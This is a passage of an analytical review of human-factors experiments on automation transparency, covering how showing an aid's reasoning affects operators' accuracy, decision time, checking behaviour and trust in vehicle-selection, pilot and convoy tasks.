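Suppose one experiment has a v of 0.01 and another a v of 0.04. If the true effect were the same in both, τ² would be 0 and the more precise experiment would get four times the weight. If τ² were 0.03, it would get only 1.75 times the weight. The model keeps one precise experiment from dominating the average, and it usually gives a wider margin of error. Tatasciore and colleagues chose it because it is more cautious than a model with a single true effect.

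On average, high transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity and made participants more inclined to agree with the aid. It did not significantly change the correct rejection rate, and the researchers conclude that the higher hit rate produced the gain in sensitivity.

The analysis presents the averages in a forest plot, which shows each experiment's estimate and margin of error above the combined result. When planning the 2025 experiments, the researchers took 0.43 standard deviations as the typical effect on accuracy in their earlier work, an effect considered small to medium by convention. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and response bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39.

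The two newest experiments were less favourable to transparency. In Experiment 1, high transparency did not detectably affect sensitivity, while response bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48. The correct rejection rate was highest with low transparency and lowest with high transparency, but the differences were not significant. The experiment mixed the two displays within one block and gave participants six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared. The researchers suspect that the mixing stopped participants from developing a routine for using the extra information, or that seeing the mission early made that information less useful.

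They removed both features in Experiment 2, and the result moved closer to the earlier ones. The difference in sensitivity among the low-transparency display, the high-transparency display and a version that let participants choose fell just short of significance (p = .07). In the combined analysis, which compares only low with high transparency, the margin of error for Experiment 2 excluded zero. The benefit was also clearer after practice. In the last of three blocks, participants using the high-transparency display had better sensitivity than those using the low-transparency display, but there was no such difference in the first block.

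All six experiments come from one research group and use the same task, the same style of display and inexperienced participants. Combining them gives a more precise estimate of the effect for that task, but does not show that the effect would appear with another task.

The analysis also appears to leave out the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which found worse sensitivity with high transparency. All four of the earlier experiments in the analysis found better sensitivity. There may be a good reason for the omission, such as a different task or different levels of transparency. But the average comes from mostly positive results, and including the 2021 experiment would make it less favourable.

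Rajabiyazdi (University of Toronto, 2023) combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The positive average from the Australian task may therefore not apply to transparent displays in general, although ten dissimilar studies may be too few to reveal an effect.

### What "more accurate use" means in practice

Papers on this task often report that transparency makes people's use of automation more accurate. The results in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* show the size of this effect in numbers of errors. Each participant completed 100 missions with each display, and the aid was right on 75 of them.

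With low transparency, the average participant refused 10.5 good recommendations and accepted 7 bad ones, for a total of 17.5 errors. With high transparency, the average participant refused about 6.8 good recommendations and accepted about 6.8 bad ones, for a total of 13.5. Almost all of the improvement came from refusing fewer good recommendations.

With either display, participants made fewer than the 25 errors they would have made by accepting all the advice. They chose the right vehicle on 86.5% of missions with the high-transparency display and 82.5% with the low-transparency display. In training, without any aid, they had chosen correctly on about 83% of missions. Training is an imperfect baseline because it consisted of only 20 missions at the start of the session, when participants had little practice. But the comparison suggests that an aid of this quality may add little unless people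 can see how it reached its advice.

The stronger inclination to agree was not necessarily a mistake either. If accepting bad advice and refusing good advice are equally serious errors, a participant with a sensitivity of 2.15 would make the fewest errors with this aid at a response bias of about −0.51. The average with high transparency was −0.39, so by that standard participants were still slightly too reluctant to accept advice. But if accepting bad advice is more than about 1.3 times as serious as refusing good advice, they were too willing to accept it.

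Accepting a plan that exposes a vehicle to an enemy may lose the vehicle, while sending a slower drone than necessary may lose only a few minutes. For missions where the main worry is that an operator will accept a dangerous plan, the Australian results give little reason to expect that a transparent display will prevent it.

### Do operators use the display to confirm or to challenge?

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the high-transparency display appears to have helped participants find errors they would otherwise have missed, while also making them readier to agree with the advice. They accepted more of the good advice (91%, up from 86%) and rejected about as much of the bad (73%, compared with 72%). If they had only become readier to agree, they would have rejected about 63% of the bad advice, so the errors they found must have roughly made up for that readiness.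 Operators may become readier to agree because they look at the display for reasons to do so and do not compare it with the map closely enough to find the errors. With the same improvement in judgement but no greater readiness to agree, participants would have accepted about 89% of the good advice and rejected about 77% of the bad. These estimates are approximate because they rest on group averages and the usual assumptions of signal detection theory.

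The same experiment allows a more direct test, because half of its participants saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. When the aid was only "somewhat" confident, they had good reason to look for errors, so a display showing the aid's workings should have been especially useful. On those missions, high transparency raised the hit rate from 85% to 89%, but the correct rejection rate only from 74% to 75%. Even with a warning, participants gained more from the display when the advice was right. When the aid was "highly" confident, the correct rejection rate was 67% with high transparency and 62% with low, but the difference was not significant, and the aid was wrong on only five such missions with each display.

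The evidence is mixed on whether people could catch more errors if they tried harder. Loft and colleagues found that when mistakes cost participants more money, they checked the advice more often and rejected more of the bad advice. This suggests they had been missing errors they could have found. But the same kind of incentive did not change the correct rejection rate in Experiment 1 of *Adaptable Automation Transparency*.

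Participants may also have noticed errors and accepted the advice anyway. Some of the aid's errors are harmless, so a participant who finds one still has to work out whether it changes which vehicle is better, and someone short of time might assume that it does not. Making errors easier to see would not solve this problem, because the difficulty would be in judging whether they matter.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* acknowledges that its data cannot show how closely participants checked the advice, or whether they looked at the information without understanding it. Participants' button choices could help to distinguish these possibilities. When the aid recommended the wrong vehicle, participants who missed the error would tend to choose "Info Accurate Plan A", while those who noticed it but thought it harmless would choose "Info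 Inaccurate Plan A". Comparing how often participants made each choice would show whether a better display should make errors easier to notice or make their consequences easier to work out.

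## Does transparency slow decisions down or speed them up?

On the Australian vehicle-selection task, participants usually made correct decisions faster when the display showed the aid's full workings. They were about one second faster than with low transparency and more than four seconds faster than with medium. In the US experiments, which explained more in text, extra information either made no difference to response time or lengthened it.

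Transparency could plausibly slow decisions down or speed them up. Every added bar, label or sentence takes time to read and relate to the map. But much of the work in the Australian task is arithmetic, and checking sums the display has already done may take less time than working them out.

### Times on the vehicle-selection task

The table gives average times for correct decisions. Time limits differed between experiments, so the times are comparable only within a row.

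| Experiment | Time limit | None or low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* | 60 s | – | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| *Deciphering Automation Transparency* | 60 s | 14.2 s (none) | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 25 s | 11.7 s (low) | – | 10.7 s |
| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Experiment 1 | 24 s | No clear difference from high | – | No clear difference from low |
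| *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Experiment 2 | 30 s | Slower (low) | – | Faster |

The largest saving, 4.5 seconds, is a quarter of the time participants needed with medium transparency. The one-second saving in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* is about 8%, or less than two minutes over 100 missions. It was significant among participants who did not see the aid's confidence (11.9 to 10.7 seconds) but not among those who did (11.4 to 10.7 seconds). The savings in these two groups did not differ significantly, so this is not good evidence that confidence information reduces the benefit.

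Experiment 1 of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* gave participants a six-second preview of the weights and environmental factors, but not the vehicles' scores. Participants could therefore work out which factors lay on a route before the timing began, which is part of the work the high-transparency display would otherwise have saved them. That may be why the experiment found no difference in time.

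In Experiment 2, which had no preview, participants decided faster with high transparency than with low, a small effect of 0.27 standard deviations. The benefit seems to depend on practice, since times with the two displays did not differ in the first of the three blocks but differed by 0.66 standard deviations in the last. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.27 compares each participant's times with the two displays, while the 0.66 compares separate groups of about 29 people.

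When the researchers pooled their group's experiments, they found that correct decisions were faster on average with high transparency. They left out the experiment that varied the time limit, since the limit itself affected how long people took. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites an earlier experiment from the same group in which people had a second task to do at the same time, and transparency made no difference to decision time.

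### Why medium transparency is the slowest

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, correct decisions took longest with medium transparency. Reading time alone doesn't explain this, because the high-transparency display contains everything in the medium display and more, so it should have been the slowest.

The likely reason is that the medium display gives the aid's final scores without the steps that led to them. In the invented mission from the second section, UAV 1 has a time score of 20 on the map, and rain on its route adds 14. If the aid calculates correctly, the medium display shows a bar of 34. To confirm that figure, a participant has to do the whole calculation by hand, finding the 20 and the rain on the map and adding 14, and then also compare the total with the bar.

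The high-transparency display shows the 20, the rain symbol, the 14 and the total of 34, so the participant only has to check that the symbol and the number match the map. When the routes have three factors, the medium display requires three sums and the high-transparency display requires three checks against the map, so high transparency should save more time on more complicated missions.

The experiment did not record these steps, so this explanation is an inference from what each display contains. The researchers credit the simple graphical symbols on the high-transparency display, which fits this explanation because those symbols show the steps. Bar graphs alone cannot be the reason, since the medium-transparency display has them too.

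Another possible reason is the green border that marks the better vehicle on each capability. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, only the high-transparency display had this border, which could speed up someone who checked nothing. But *Deciphering Automation Transparency* found a similar gap of 4.2 seconds between medium and high transparency, and the display it describes had no such border.

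The comparison between no added information and medium transparency is harder to interpret, because only participants who saw added information had to judge its accuracy after each choice. The researchers think these participants probably checked it while still choosing. Some of the extra 5.7 seconds with medium transparency may therefore come from this checking rather than from the display itself.

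The additional task might also explain an apparent conflict between two experiments. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, decisions took 1.5 seconds longer with high transparency than with no added information. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, where participants were not asked about the information's accuracy, decisions were one second faster with high transparency than with low. But a difference of 1.5 seconds between groups of fewer than 50 people could easily be due to chance.

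Participants also decided more slowly with medium transparency than with high when the aid made no recommendation. In those missions they used the scores to make their own choice, so weighing advice cannot be the only cause of the delay. Having a recommendation shortened correct decisions slightly, from an average of 17.4 seconds to 16.1.

### Text and symbols

The US experiments gave less favourable results. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, participants performed better when the agent showed its reasoning and uncertainties, but took longer to respond. Stowers and colleagues attributed the slower responses to the time needed to process the information, although participants did not report a significantly higher workload. Mercado and colleagues found that accuracy improved without an increase in response time.

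Bhaskara's 2017 review describes three more US experiments. In the convoy task, giving a reason for a change of route did not affect how long participants took to decide. In the other two, participants guided a simulated team of soldiers and had to reach the destination with enough resources left. In the first of these, extra information did not change how long they spent at checkpoints. The second added a robot with its own fuel and battery to manage. Participants stayed longer at checkpoints if they saw the agent's reasoning, but they used less fuel. Adding predictions to the reasoning did not lengthen the stops further, but fuel use went back up.

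*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* suggests that its displays saved time because they used icons and graphs, whereas other studies typically used text. Text would be a slow way to present the same calculations. The entry for UAV 1's time might read "34, made up of 20 for the route and 14 for rain", and the participant would have to read six such entries, three for each vehicle, and remember or reread them to compare the vehicles. In the graph, the two bars for each capability are side by side, and the symbols are the same as those on the map.

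The evidence for this suggestion is indirect, because the US displays also contained graphics. Mercado and colleagues combined coloured wedges with a table of text, and Stowers and colleagues combined a graphic of each plan's projected success with written statements. These mixtures were similar, but only one of the two experiments found longer response times. Graphic displays can also be slow, as the medium display was. The tasks differed too. Mercado and colleagues' participants had to compare the plans with messages from outside the aid, and a graph of the aid's calculations could not have made that comparison for them.

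A proper test of words against symbols would present the same reasoning in both forms, which none of these experiments did. It would also include information that is hard to draw. A bar can show that rain adds 14, but a sentence may be the clearest way to say that the agent assumes a search will be short.

Van de Merwe and colleagues cite other experiments in which transparent displays saved time. Operators responded faster to system faults, began evasive manoeuvres with unmanned aircraft sooner and needed less time to judge plans for a joint mission of helicopters and unmanned aircraft.

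Letting people choose what to read may reduce the time that extra information adds to decisions. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes an earlier experiment in which participants who could request information as needed asked for the fullest version on 68% of trials. They decided faster than those who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, with similar accuracy. But having to go through every level may have made the fixed order unusually slow. Experiment 2 of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* instead used ordinary displays that showed everything at once as the comparison, and participants who could choose were neither clearly faster nor clearly slower.

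### Fast because of better checking, or because of less?

The Australian average decision times include only correct decisions, but participants can make correct decisions without checking. If an aid is right 75% of the time, a participant who accepts its recommendations without reading the display will also be right 75% of the time, and those quick decisions will lower the average. A lower average may therefore mean that participants checked more efficiently or that they checked less.

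The error rates rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, in which the high-transparency display in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* did not help anyone check recommendations, and participants saved time only by accepting some of them unread. If each unread acceptance took three seconds, participants would have had to do this on about one mission in eight to bring the average down from 11.7 to 10.7 seconds. Their correct rejection rate would then have fallen from 72% to about 63%, but it was 73%. However, participants might have skipped some checks and done the others better, which could explain both the faster average and the steady correct rejection rate.

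Participants rated the work as less demanding with high transparency than with medium in both *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (53.0 against 57.6 out of 100) and *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (52.9 against 59.3). The work could have felt easier because the display did the calculations or because participants did less checking, and the ratings don't show which.

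Slower decisions are not necessarily better. Participants in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* took 12.0 seconds to decide when the aid was only "somewhat" confident and 10.3 seconds when it was "highly" confident. They were more cautious in the slower missions, rejecting more of the bad advice but also more of the good, and their ability to tell good advice from bad was about the same in both.

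To separate efficient checking from a lack of checking, researchers would need to look at times and errors together:

| Measure | If participants check more efficiently | If participants check less |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections of bad advice | At least as common, and faster | Less common, and no faster |
| Acceptances of bad advice | Not especially fast | Common among the fastest decisions |
| Missions with more factors to check | Still take longer, but by less | Take hardly any longer |

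Rejection times are informative because participants usually have to find an error before rejecting a recommendation, unless they are guessing. If only acceptances become faster, the display is probably leading people to stop looking for errors.

The best evidence for efficient checking comes from *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. When participants received recommendations, they judged correctly on 93% of missions whether the display's information was accurate. The information was accurate on about two-thirds of missions, so they could not have scored this well by always pressing "Accurate". Scores did not differ significantly between medium and high transparency, but participants with high transparency were about four seconds faster. They seem to have done much the same checking in less time. However, being asked repeatedly about accuracy may have prompted them to check.

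*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that participants decided faster with a more reliable aid, apparently because they checked less. They made correct decisions in 14.3 seconds when the aid was 90% reliable and 17.2 seconds when it was 65% reliable. Participants with high transparency correctly rejected wrong advice 65% of the time with the more reliable aid and 76% of the time with the less reliable one. The researchers conclude that these participants probably examined the display less closely when the aid was usually right. The more reliable aid also gave people fewer difficult missions because it made fewer errors, but that cannot explain the whole difference, since the effects were at least as strong on the 90 missions that were identical for both groups.

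In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) averaged decision times in the convoy task separately for correct rejections and wrong acceptances, as this test requires. The same breakdown should be possible for the Australian task. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, for example, participants saw their decision time after every mission, including those they got wrong, so the computer must have measured the times that the published averages leave out.

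## Does transparency change how often operators check for themselves?

A vehicle-selection experiment and a study of airline pilots both counted how often people checked an aid's advice. In both, people checked less often when the display showed more information about the advice. Whether that is safe depends on why they checked less. Repeating a whole calculation is wasted effort if the display already shows its workings. But people may also skip checks they still need because a display merely looks thorough.

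### Paying to check

In the experiment by Loft and colleagues (2023), participants had to pay to check the aid's advice with a calculator, and they lost more money for mistakes on high-risk missions. Each participant used only one of the two transparency levels, so comparing the levels also means comparing different people.

The charge represents the time and attention that a check takes in real work. If the calculator had been free, participants would have had little reason not to check everything.

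| Outcome | Effect of high risk | Effect of high transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the calculator | More | Less |
| Accuracy | More rejections of wrong advice | No improvement |
| Decision time | Longer | Removed the extra time that high risk caused |
| Workload | Higher | No change |

Loft and colleagues do not see the extra checking and workload on high-risk missions as necessarily a problem, because participants also rejected more of the wrong advice.

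Transparency reduced checking without making decisions more accurate. It also removed the extra time that participants otherwise spent on high-risk missions. This time saving may be a result of the reduced checking rather than a separate benefit, since using a calculator to check takes time.

Loft and colleagues count both reductions in favour of transparency. They are right if the skipped checks would have added little to what participants could already see on the display. Working out when an operator should check at all helps to judge whether this is so.

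### When is a check worth its cost?

An operator who recalculates every recommendation gains little from having an aid. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* draws on engineers' models of supervisory monitoring, in which people look at information more when its expected value is high and less when it takes more effort to reach. Some theorists conclude that it is sensible to check an aid less if it has usually been right.

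For a single recommendation that the operator would otherwise accept, the idea comes down to one comparison. The operator should check if

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose, using invented figures, that checking the aid with a calculator costs 5 cents and catches 90% of its errors. The aid is wrong 20% of the time, and a wrong decision costs 20 cents on a low-risk mission and $1 on a high-risk one. On a low-risk mission, a check saves an average of 0.20 × 0.90 × 20, or 3.6 cents, which is less than its 5-cent cost. On a high-risk mission, it saves an average of 18 cents. A participant who wants to keep as much money as possible should therefore check only on high-risk missions.

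Changing the aid's reliability changes the answer:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Value of a check, low risk | Value of a check, high risk |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 6.3 cents | 31.5 cents |
| 20% | 3.6 cents | 18 cents |
| 10% | 1.8 cents | 9 cents |
| 5% | 0.9 cents | 4.5 cents |

With the least reliable aid, every mission is worth checking. With the most reliable one, none is, even when a mistake costs $1.

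However, even a highly reliable aid can be worth checking. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and each error loses a $50,000 vehicle, a check that finds 90% of errors is worth $45 on average. An operator who stops checking because the aid is nearly always right has considered how rarely it errs, but not the size of the loss or the chance that a check would prevent it.

Few participants would do this arithmetic, but the account does not depend on it, because it predicts only the direction in which checking should change. Checking also depends on how likely the operator thinks an error is, which may differ from the true probability. Participants can correct a false impression in experiments that tell them after every mission whether the aid was right. An operator who rarely checks and gets no such feedback will miss errors without knowing it, and may come to think the aid is more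 reliable than it is.

The formula covers advice that the operator is inclined to accept, where a check can prevent misuse of the aid. An operator who distrusts the aid may be inclined to refuse good advice, and a check can then prevent disuse by showing that the advice is sound. If a doubtful-looking recommendation has a 65% chance of being right, and wrongly refusing it costs 20 cents, a check that confirms 90% of sound advice is worth 11.7 cents.

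### A replacement for the check, or only reassurance?

In this account, transparency affects which errors people can find by looking. Participants look at the display and the map before paying for the calculator, and may spot an error that way. The calculator then helps only with the errors they missed.

With the same invented prices, suppose that 20 of 100 high-risk missions come with wrong advice. If participants with the less transparent display spot 8 of the 20 errors by eye and never mistake good advice for bad, 12 of the remaining 92 recommendations are wrong, so each has a 13% chance of error. A calculator check is then worth 11.7 cents, enough that they should pay for it.

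With a more transparent display, participants might spot 16 errors by eye. That leaves 4 errors among the remaining 84 recommendations, a 4.8% chance of error, so checking one with the calculator is worth only 4.3 cents. Participants should then stop using the calculator, because they already catch most of the errors by comparing the display with the map.

But perhaps the more transparent display does not help operators find more errors. They still spot only 8, but the bars and symbols look so complete that they assume few remain. In this case too, they stop using the calculator, this time mistakenly.

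| Case | Errors found by eye | Errors found with the calculator | Charges for checking | Cost of missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less transparent display | 8 | 10.8 | $4.60 | $1.20 | $5.80 |
| More transparent display replaces the check | 16 | 0 | $0 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| More transparent display only reassures | 8 | 0 | $0 | $12.00 | $12.00 |

The number of calculator checks is the same in the last two cases. Errors help distinguish them, but only partly. Even when the display does replace the check, participants reject fewer bad recommendations than before (16 instead of 18.8). They are still better off, because they save more in charges than they lose through the extra mistakes. Lower accuracy would therefore not prove that they had been careless.

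Loft and colleagues found that participants checked less with high transparency, with no gain in accuracy. If participants had been catching many errors with the calculator and the display had merely reassured them, accuracy should have dropped noticeably. The result therefore counts against the most worrying version of the reassurance explanation, in which people give up useful checks without any benefit.

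The effect of risk strengthens this argument a little. Participants checked more and rejected bad advice more often on high-risk missions, which suggests that the calculator was helping them find errors. If so, participants who used it less must have found some of those errors another way, most likely on the display. However, people may also look harder, or refuse advice more readily, when a mistake would be more serious, which could explain some of the extra rejections.

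A small loss of accuracy could also go undetected. Suppose that high transparency cut use of the calculator from 30% of missions to 20%, and that participants chose which missions to check roughly at random. If they missed 60% of errors by eye but would catch 90% of those with the calculator, the correct rejection rate would fall by 10% × 60% × 90%, or 5.4 percentage points. If correct rejection rates varied as much as in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (a standard deviation of about 20 points), an experiment with 50 people in each group would usually be too small to detect that loss, because the margin of error on the difference between displays would be about 8 points either way.

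Researchers could also use the same kind of experiment to look at missions where the advice was wrong and participants did not use the calculator, and compare how often they rejected the advice with each display. They should reject it more often with high transparency if the display replaces the check, but no more often than with less transparency if it only reassures them.

Since people choose which missions to leave unchecked, the cleanest test would remove the calculator on randomly selected missions. Researchers could then compare how much accuracy each group lost without it. Participants whose display had replaced the calculator would lose little accuracy.

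When participants in Experiment 1 of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* could choose between low and high transparency, they chose high transparency on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Higher stakes did not improve their accuracy either.

The researchers doubt that participants took the risk lightly, because they had told participants about the larger deductions and had used the same method as Loft and colleagues. Difficulty did matter. Participants rated the missions for which they chose high transparency at 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, against 3.9 for the others. They seem to have asked for help when they expected the decision to be hard, rather than when a mistake would bring a larger deduction.

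The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because requesting a fuller display and checking advice are different choices. An operator can request more detail and then accept the advice without reading that detail. But under the expected-value account, stakes should affect both choices, and here they clearly affected only one.

### Pilots who could look up the weather

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016), Sadler, Battiste and colleagues at NASA observed 12 airline pilots checking a planner's recommendations. In each of six scenarios, a pilot acted as a ground operator who had to find new landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure. The planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. The simulated aircraft were airliners with reduced crews rather than unmanned vehicles, but the job was similar.

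The pilots saw three versions of the advice. The first gave the recommendation with basic facts such as the runway's length and distance. The second added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt, for example 55%. The third also explained the estimate, with statements about the route, the approach and the landing.

With every version, pilots could open the airport's weather broadcast and approach charts, which held information the planner had used. The computer logged whether they did, and whether they explored other options by asking the planner about different airports or looking up the weather there.

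| What the pilots did | Aircraft | Recommendation only | Estimate added, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the source information | Low risk | About 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the source information | High risk | 65% | 41–44% |
| Explored other options | Low risk | 74% | 37–38% |
| Explored other options | High risk | 73% | 76–78% |

"High risk" here means that even the best airport offered only a 40–65% chance of landing at the first attempt. For low-risk aircraft, the best airport offered at least an 80% chance.

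The estimate cut checking sharply, and the effect of transparency on checking was significant (p = .015). Adding the reasons made almost no further difference. This fits poorly with the idea that pilots checked less because they could verify the advice from the display, since the reasons should then have been more useful than the estimate. A single percentage does not show the wind, the cloud or the state of the runway, so a pilot who accepts it is relying on the planner's assessment of them.

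The estimated chance of success could still have helped pilots judge where checking was worthwhile. When they could see the estimate, they looked for alternatives about three-quarters of the time if the recommended landing was risky, and half as often if it was safe. The expected-value account predicts this difference, because there is little to gain by searching for something better than a 90% chance of success. When pilots could not see the estimate, they looked for alternatives equally often in safe and risky cases, so they must have spent much of their effort on aircraft that did not need it.

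Sadler and colleagues noticed that the pilots treated the two kinds of check differently. The pilots appeared to believe the planner when it estimated a low chance of success, since they still checked the weather less often than they had without the estimate. But they did not assume that the planner had found the best available airport. The paper's summary reports more checking at high risk, but the overall difference (49% against 43%) was not significant. With only 12 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

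The study cannot show whether the pilots were right to check less because, by the planner's own calculations, no option was ever better than the one it recommended. A pilot who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have done as well as one who examined every chart. To learn how much checking less would have hurt the pilots' decisions, the researchers would have needed to plant errors, such as an estimate based on an old weather report.

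The pilots also complained that, to evaluate a recommendation properly, they had to go through menus for the weather broadcasts and charts. Many wanted this information to appear automatically beside the advice, which would make checking easier without reducing their desire to check. Showing it there might have been a better use of the screen than the written reasons, which the pilots seem to have largely ignored when deciding whether to check.

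### Less checking with a more reliable aid

If people check more when errors are more likely, they should check a reliable aid less, and a transparent display might prevent them from becoming too relaxed. The 2023 experiment in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested this with aids that were 65% or 90% reliable. The researchers did not give participants these figures, but told one group that errors might be "relatively common" and the other that the aid was "highly reliable" though not perfect. Participants could therefore judge the aid's reliability from both the description and their own experience.

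When the aid's advice was right, medium transparency produced much lower hit rates with the 65% reliable aid than with the 90% reliable aid, by about one standard deviation. With high transparency, there was no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to participants being able to judge each recommendation on its merits instead of relying on the aid's record.

In this case, a check confirms advice that the operator might otherwise reject. Participants with the unreliable aid had good reason to distrust its advice, and therefore the most reason to check it. The high-transparency display would help them most because it made checking easier by sparing them the arithmetic.

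The researchers describe the result as protection against disuse. That is slightly too strong because, under their strict definition of a hit, some of the improvement may have come from operators understanding the information better rather than rejecting good advice less often.

High transparency gave no such protection against bad advice. Participants with high transparency rejected 65% of the wrong recommendations when the aid was more reliable, compared with 76% when it was less reliable, probably because they examined the display less closely.

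This does not prove that transparency made people careless, because participants using the 90% aid rejected wrong recommendations about equally often with medium transparency (67%) and high transparency (65%). The high-transparency display showed the aid's errors more plainly, but it did not help participants reject more of them.

The drop from 76% to 65% is also uncertain. The reported p value of .02 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .04. The test of whether transparency changed the effect of reliability was not significant (p = .12). Each participant with the 90% aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions, so one decision could change their correct rejection rate by at least eight percentage points.

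A lower rejection rate does not necessarily mean more mistakes in total, because a person who checks a reliable aid less often can still accept fewer bad recommendations than a person who carefully checks an unreliable one. If every mission with inaccurate information had also brought a wrong recommendation, participants with high transparency would have accepted about 4 bad recommendations from the 90% aid and about 10 from the 65% aid. The true numbers are lower, because some of the inaccurate information did not lead to a wrong recommendation.

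The researchers inferred the reduced scrutiny from rejection rates and decision times. A smaller experiment measured it more directly by recording, among other things, how often participants accepted advice without verifying it. *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) tested 32 people on tasks with a simulated swarm, a group of coordinating vehicles that a person directs as a whole. The automation was right 70% or 90% of the time, and participants worked with or without transparency.

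Participants accepted more advice without verification when the automation was more reliable. They also accepted more of both the good and the bad advice. This supports the inference about reduced scrutiny in the 2023 experiment, at least for reliability. Transparency made decisions more accurate overall but did not change the effect of reliability on any measure.

In the swarm experiment, people who trusted the automation because it was reliable tended to misuse it more, rejecting less of its bad advice, while those who trusted it because it was transparent tended to reject more. If transparency had merely reassured people, they should have rejected less bad advice, not more. These correlations come from only 32 people and cannot show that transparency caused the better decisions, but they suggest that an operator can rely more on an aid and still examine it just as carefully.

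### Reasons that point to the right evidence

The experiments so far suggest that people check less when a display shows them more information. In some tasks, though, explaining the advice may make checking easier and so more common. Wright and colleagues designed their convoy experiments, reported together in 2017, to study complacency, by which they meant accepting the agent's suggestion when it was wrong.

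In the first experiment, 60 participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles on a route with possible hazards, which appeared as icons on a map. A commander sent messages saying whether each hazard was real or had cleared. Over three missions, the agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants had all the information they needed to decide without the agent, so an error usually meant they had not used that information.

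Each participant was in one of three groups, which differed in how much the agent explained.

| What the agent gave | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Share of wrong suggestions rejected | Average time for a wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 46% | 8.0 s |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 81% | 6.1 s |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 56% | 7.9 s |

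Participants varied widely around the averages. Eight accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. Of the 17 who accepted none, 15 had seen reasons.

The operator still has to do the checking, but a reason as short as "dense fog" indicates which of the commander's messages to recall or reread. If the commander reported in that message that the fog had cleared, the operator can reject the suggestion. In the expected-value account, the reason makes the check easier and more likely to succeed. A display of finished calculations could instead discourage checking, because it gives people less reason to go back to the map.

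Lack of time does not explain why participants who were given no reasons for suggestions did so badly. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so they could have thought through what the commander had reported. Many did not, which suggests that the mental effort of checking can deter people even when they have time.

Participants who also saw the age of the report accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues think participants responded to the ambiguity by deferring to the agent. Unlike the reason, the age raised another question without pointing them to evidence that would answer it.

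Participants who saw only the reason were also the fastest when they accepted a wrong suggestion. Wright and colleagues had expected quick decisions to indicate complacency, and these participants may have accepted the suggestions without thinking. But their average time comes from only 11 people, because the other nine in the group never accepted a wrong suggestion. All three groups took about the same time to make correct rejections, so the reason seems to have helped people find errors without slowing them down.

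The second experiment gave participants information about the alternative route as well as the current one. The agent's reasons had little effect on how many wrong suggestions they accepted, perhaps because participants had more evidence of their own and relied less on the agent to show them what to look at. Adding the age of the report again seemed to reduce performance, and decisions became quicker, which suggests that people gave up on working out the answer. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment.

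Wright and colleagues measured complacency by its results, so their data would look the same whether a participant read the right message and misunderstood it or never read it.

### What eye movements have added

The convoy experiment included an eye tracker, which could in principle tell those two participants apart, but Wright and colleagues used it to estimate mental effort. They had complete data for 36 of the 60 participants on pupil size, the number of fixations (moments when the eyes came to rest) and how long the fixations lasted. None of these measures differed significantly between the three groups. People who saw only the suggestion made about 4,900 fixations, those who also saw a reason made about 4,800, and those who saw the age of the report as well made about 5,100.

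These figures are averages over whole missions of about half an hour, during which participants were also watching camera feeds for threats. They cannot show whether someone looked at the commander's message in the few seconds before accepting a suggestion. The tracker recorded where on the screen people were looking, so researchers could use such data to check this. They would need to count looks at the relevant message between the agent's suggestion and the participant's decision, then compare the counts for wrong suggestions that participants caught and those they missed.

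The Army study *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025) used eye tracking to examine how 24 Army aviators watched automation while doing several simulated flight tasks at once. Either the aviators chose when to hand over a task, or the software took it over when it estimated that their workload called for it. The display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions in some sessions but not in others.

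The transparent display changed how the aviators scanned the screen. Their workload rose, and they monitored the systems and understood the situation less well than with the plainer display. They also watched automated tasks more than necessary, but being able to choose when to hand a task over reduced this. Transparency alone did not significantly increase their trust.

The aviators had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the study does not show whether transparency helps people catch bad advice. It does show that looking at automation more often can be a drawback, especially for someone with other work to do. The results may differ from those of the vehicle-selection task because the high-transparency display there saved participants some arithmetic, whereas the aviators' display gave them more to read while they were already busy.

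## Does transparency raise trust, and is that trust well placed?

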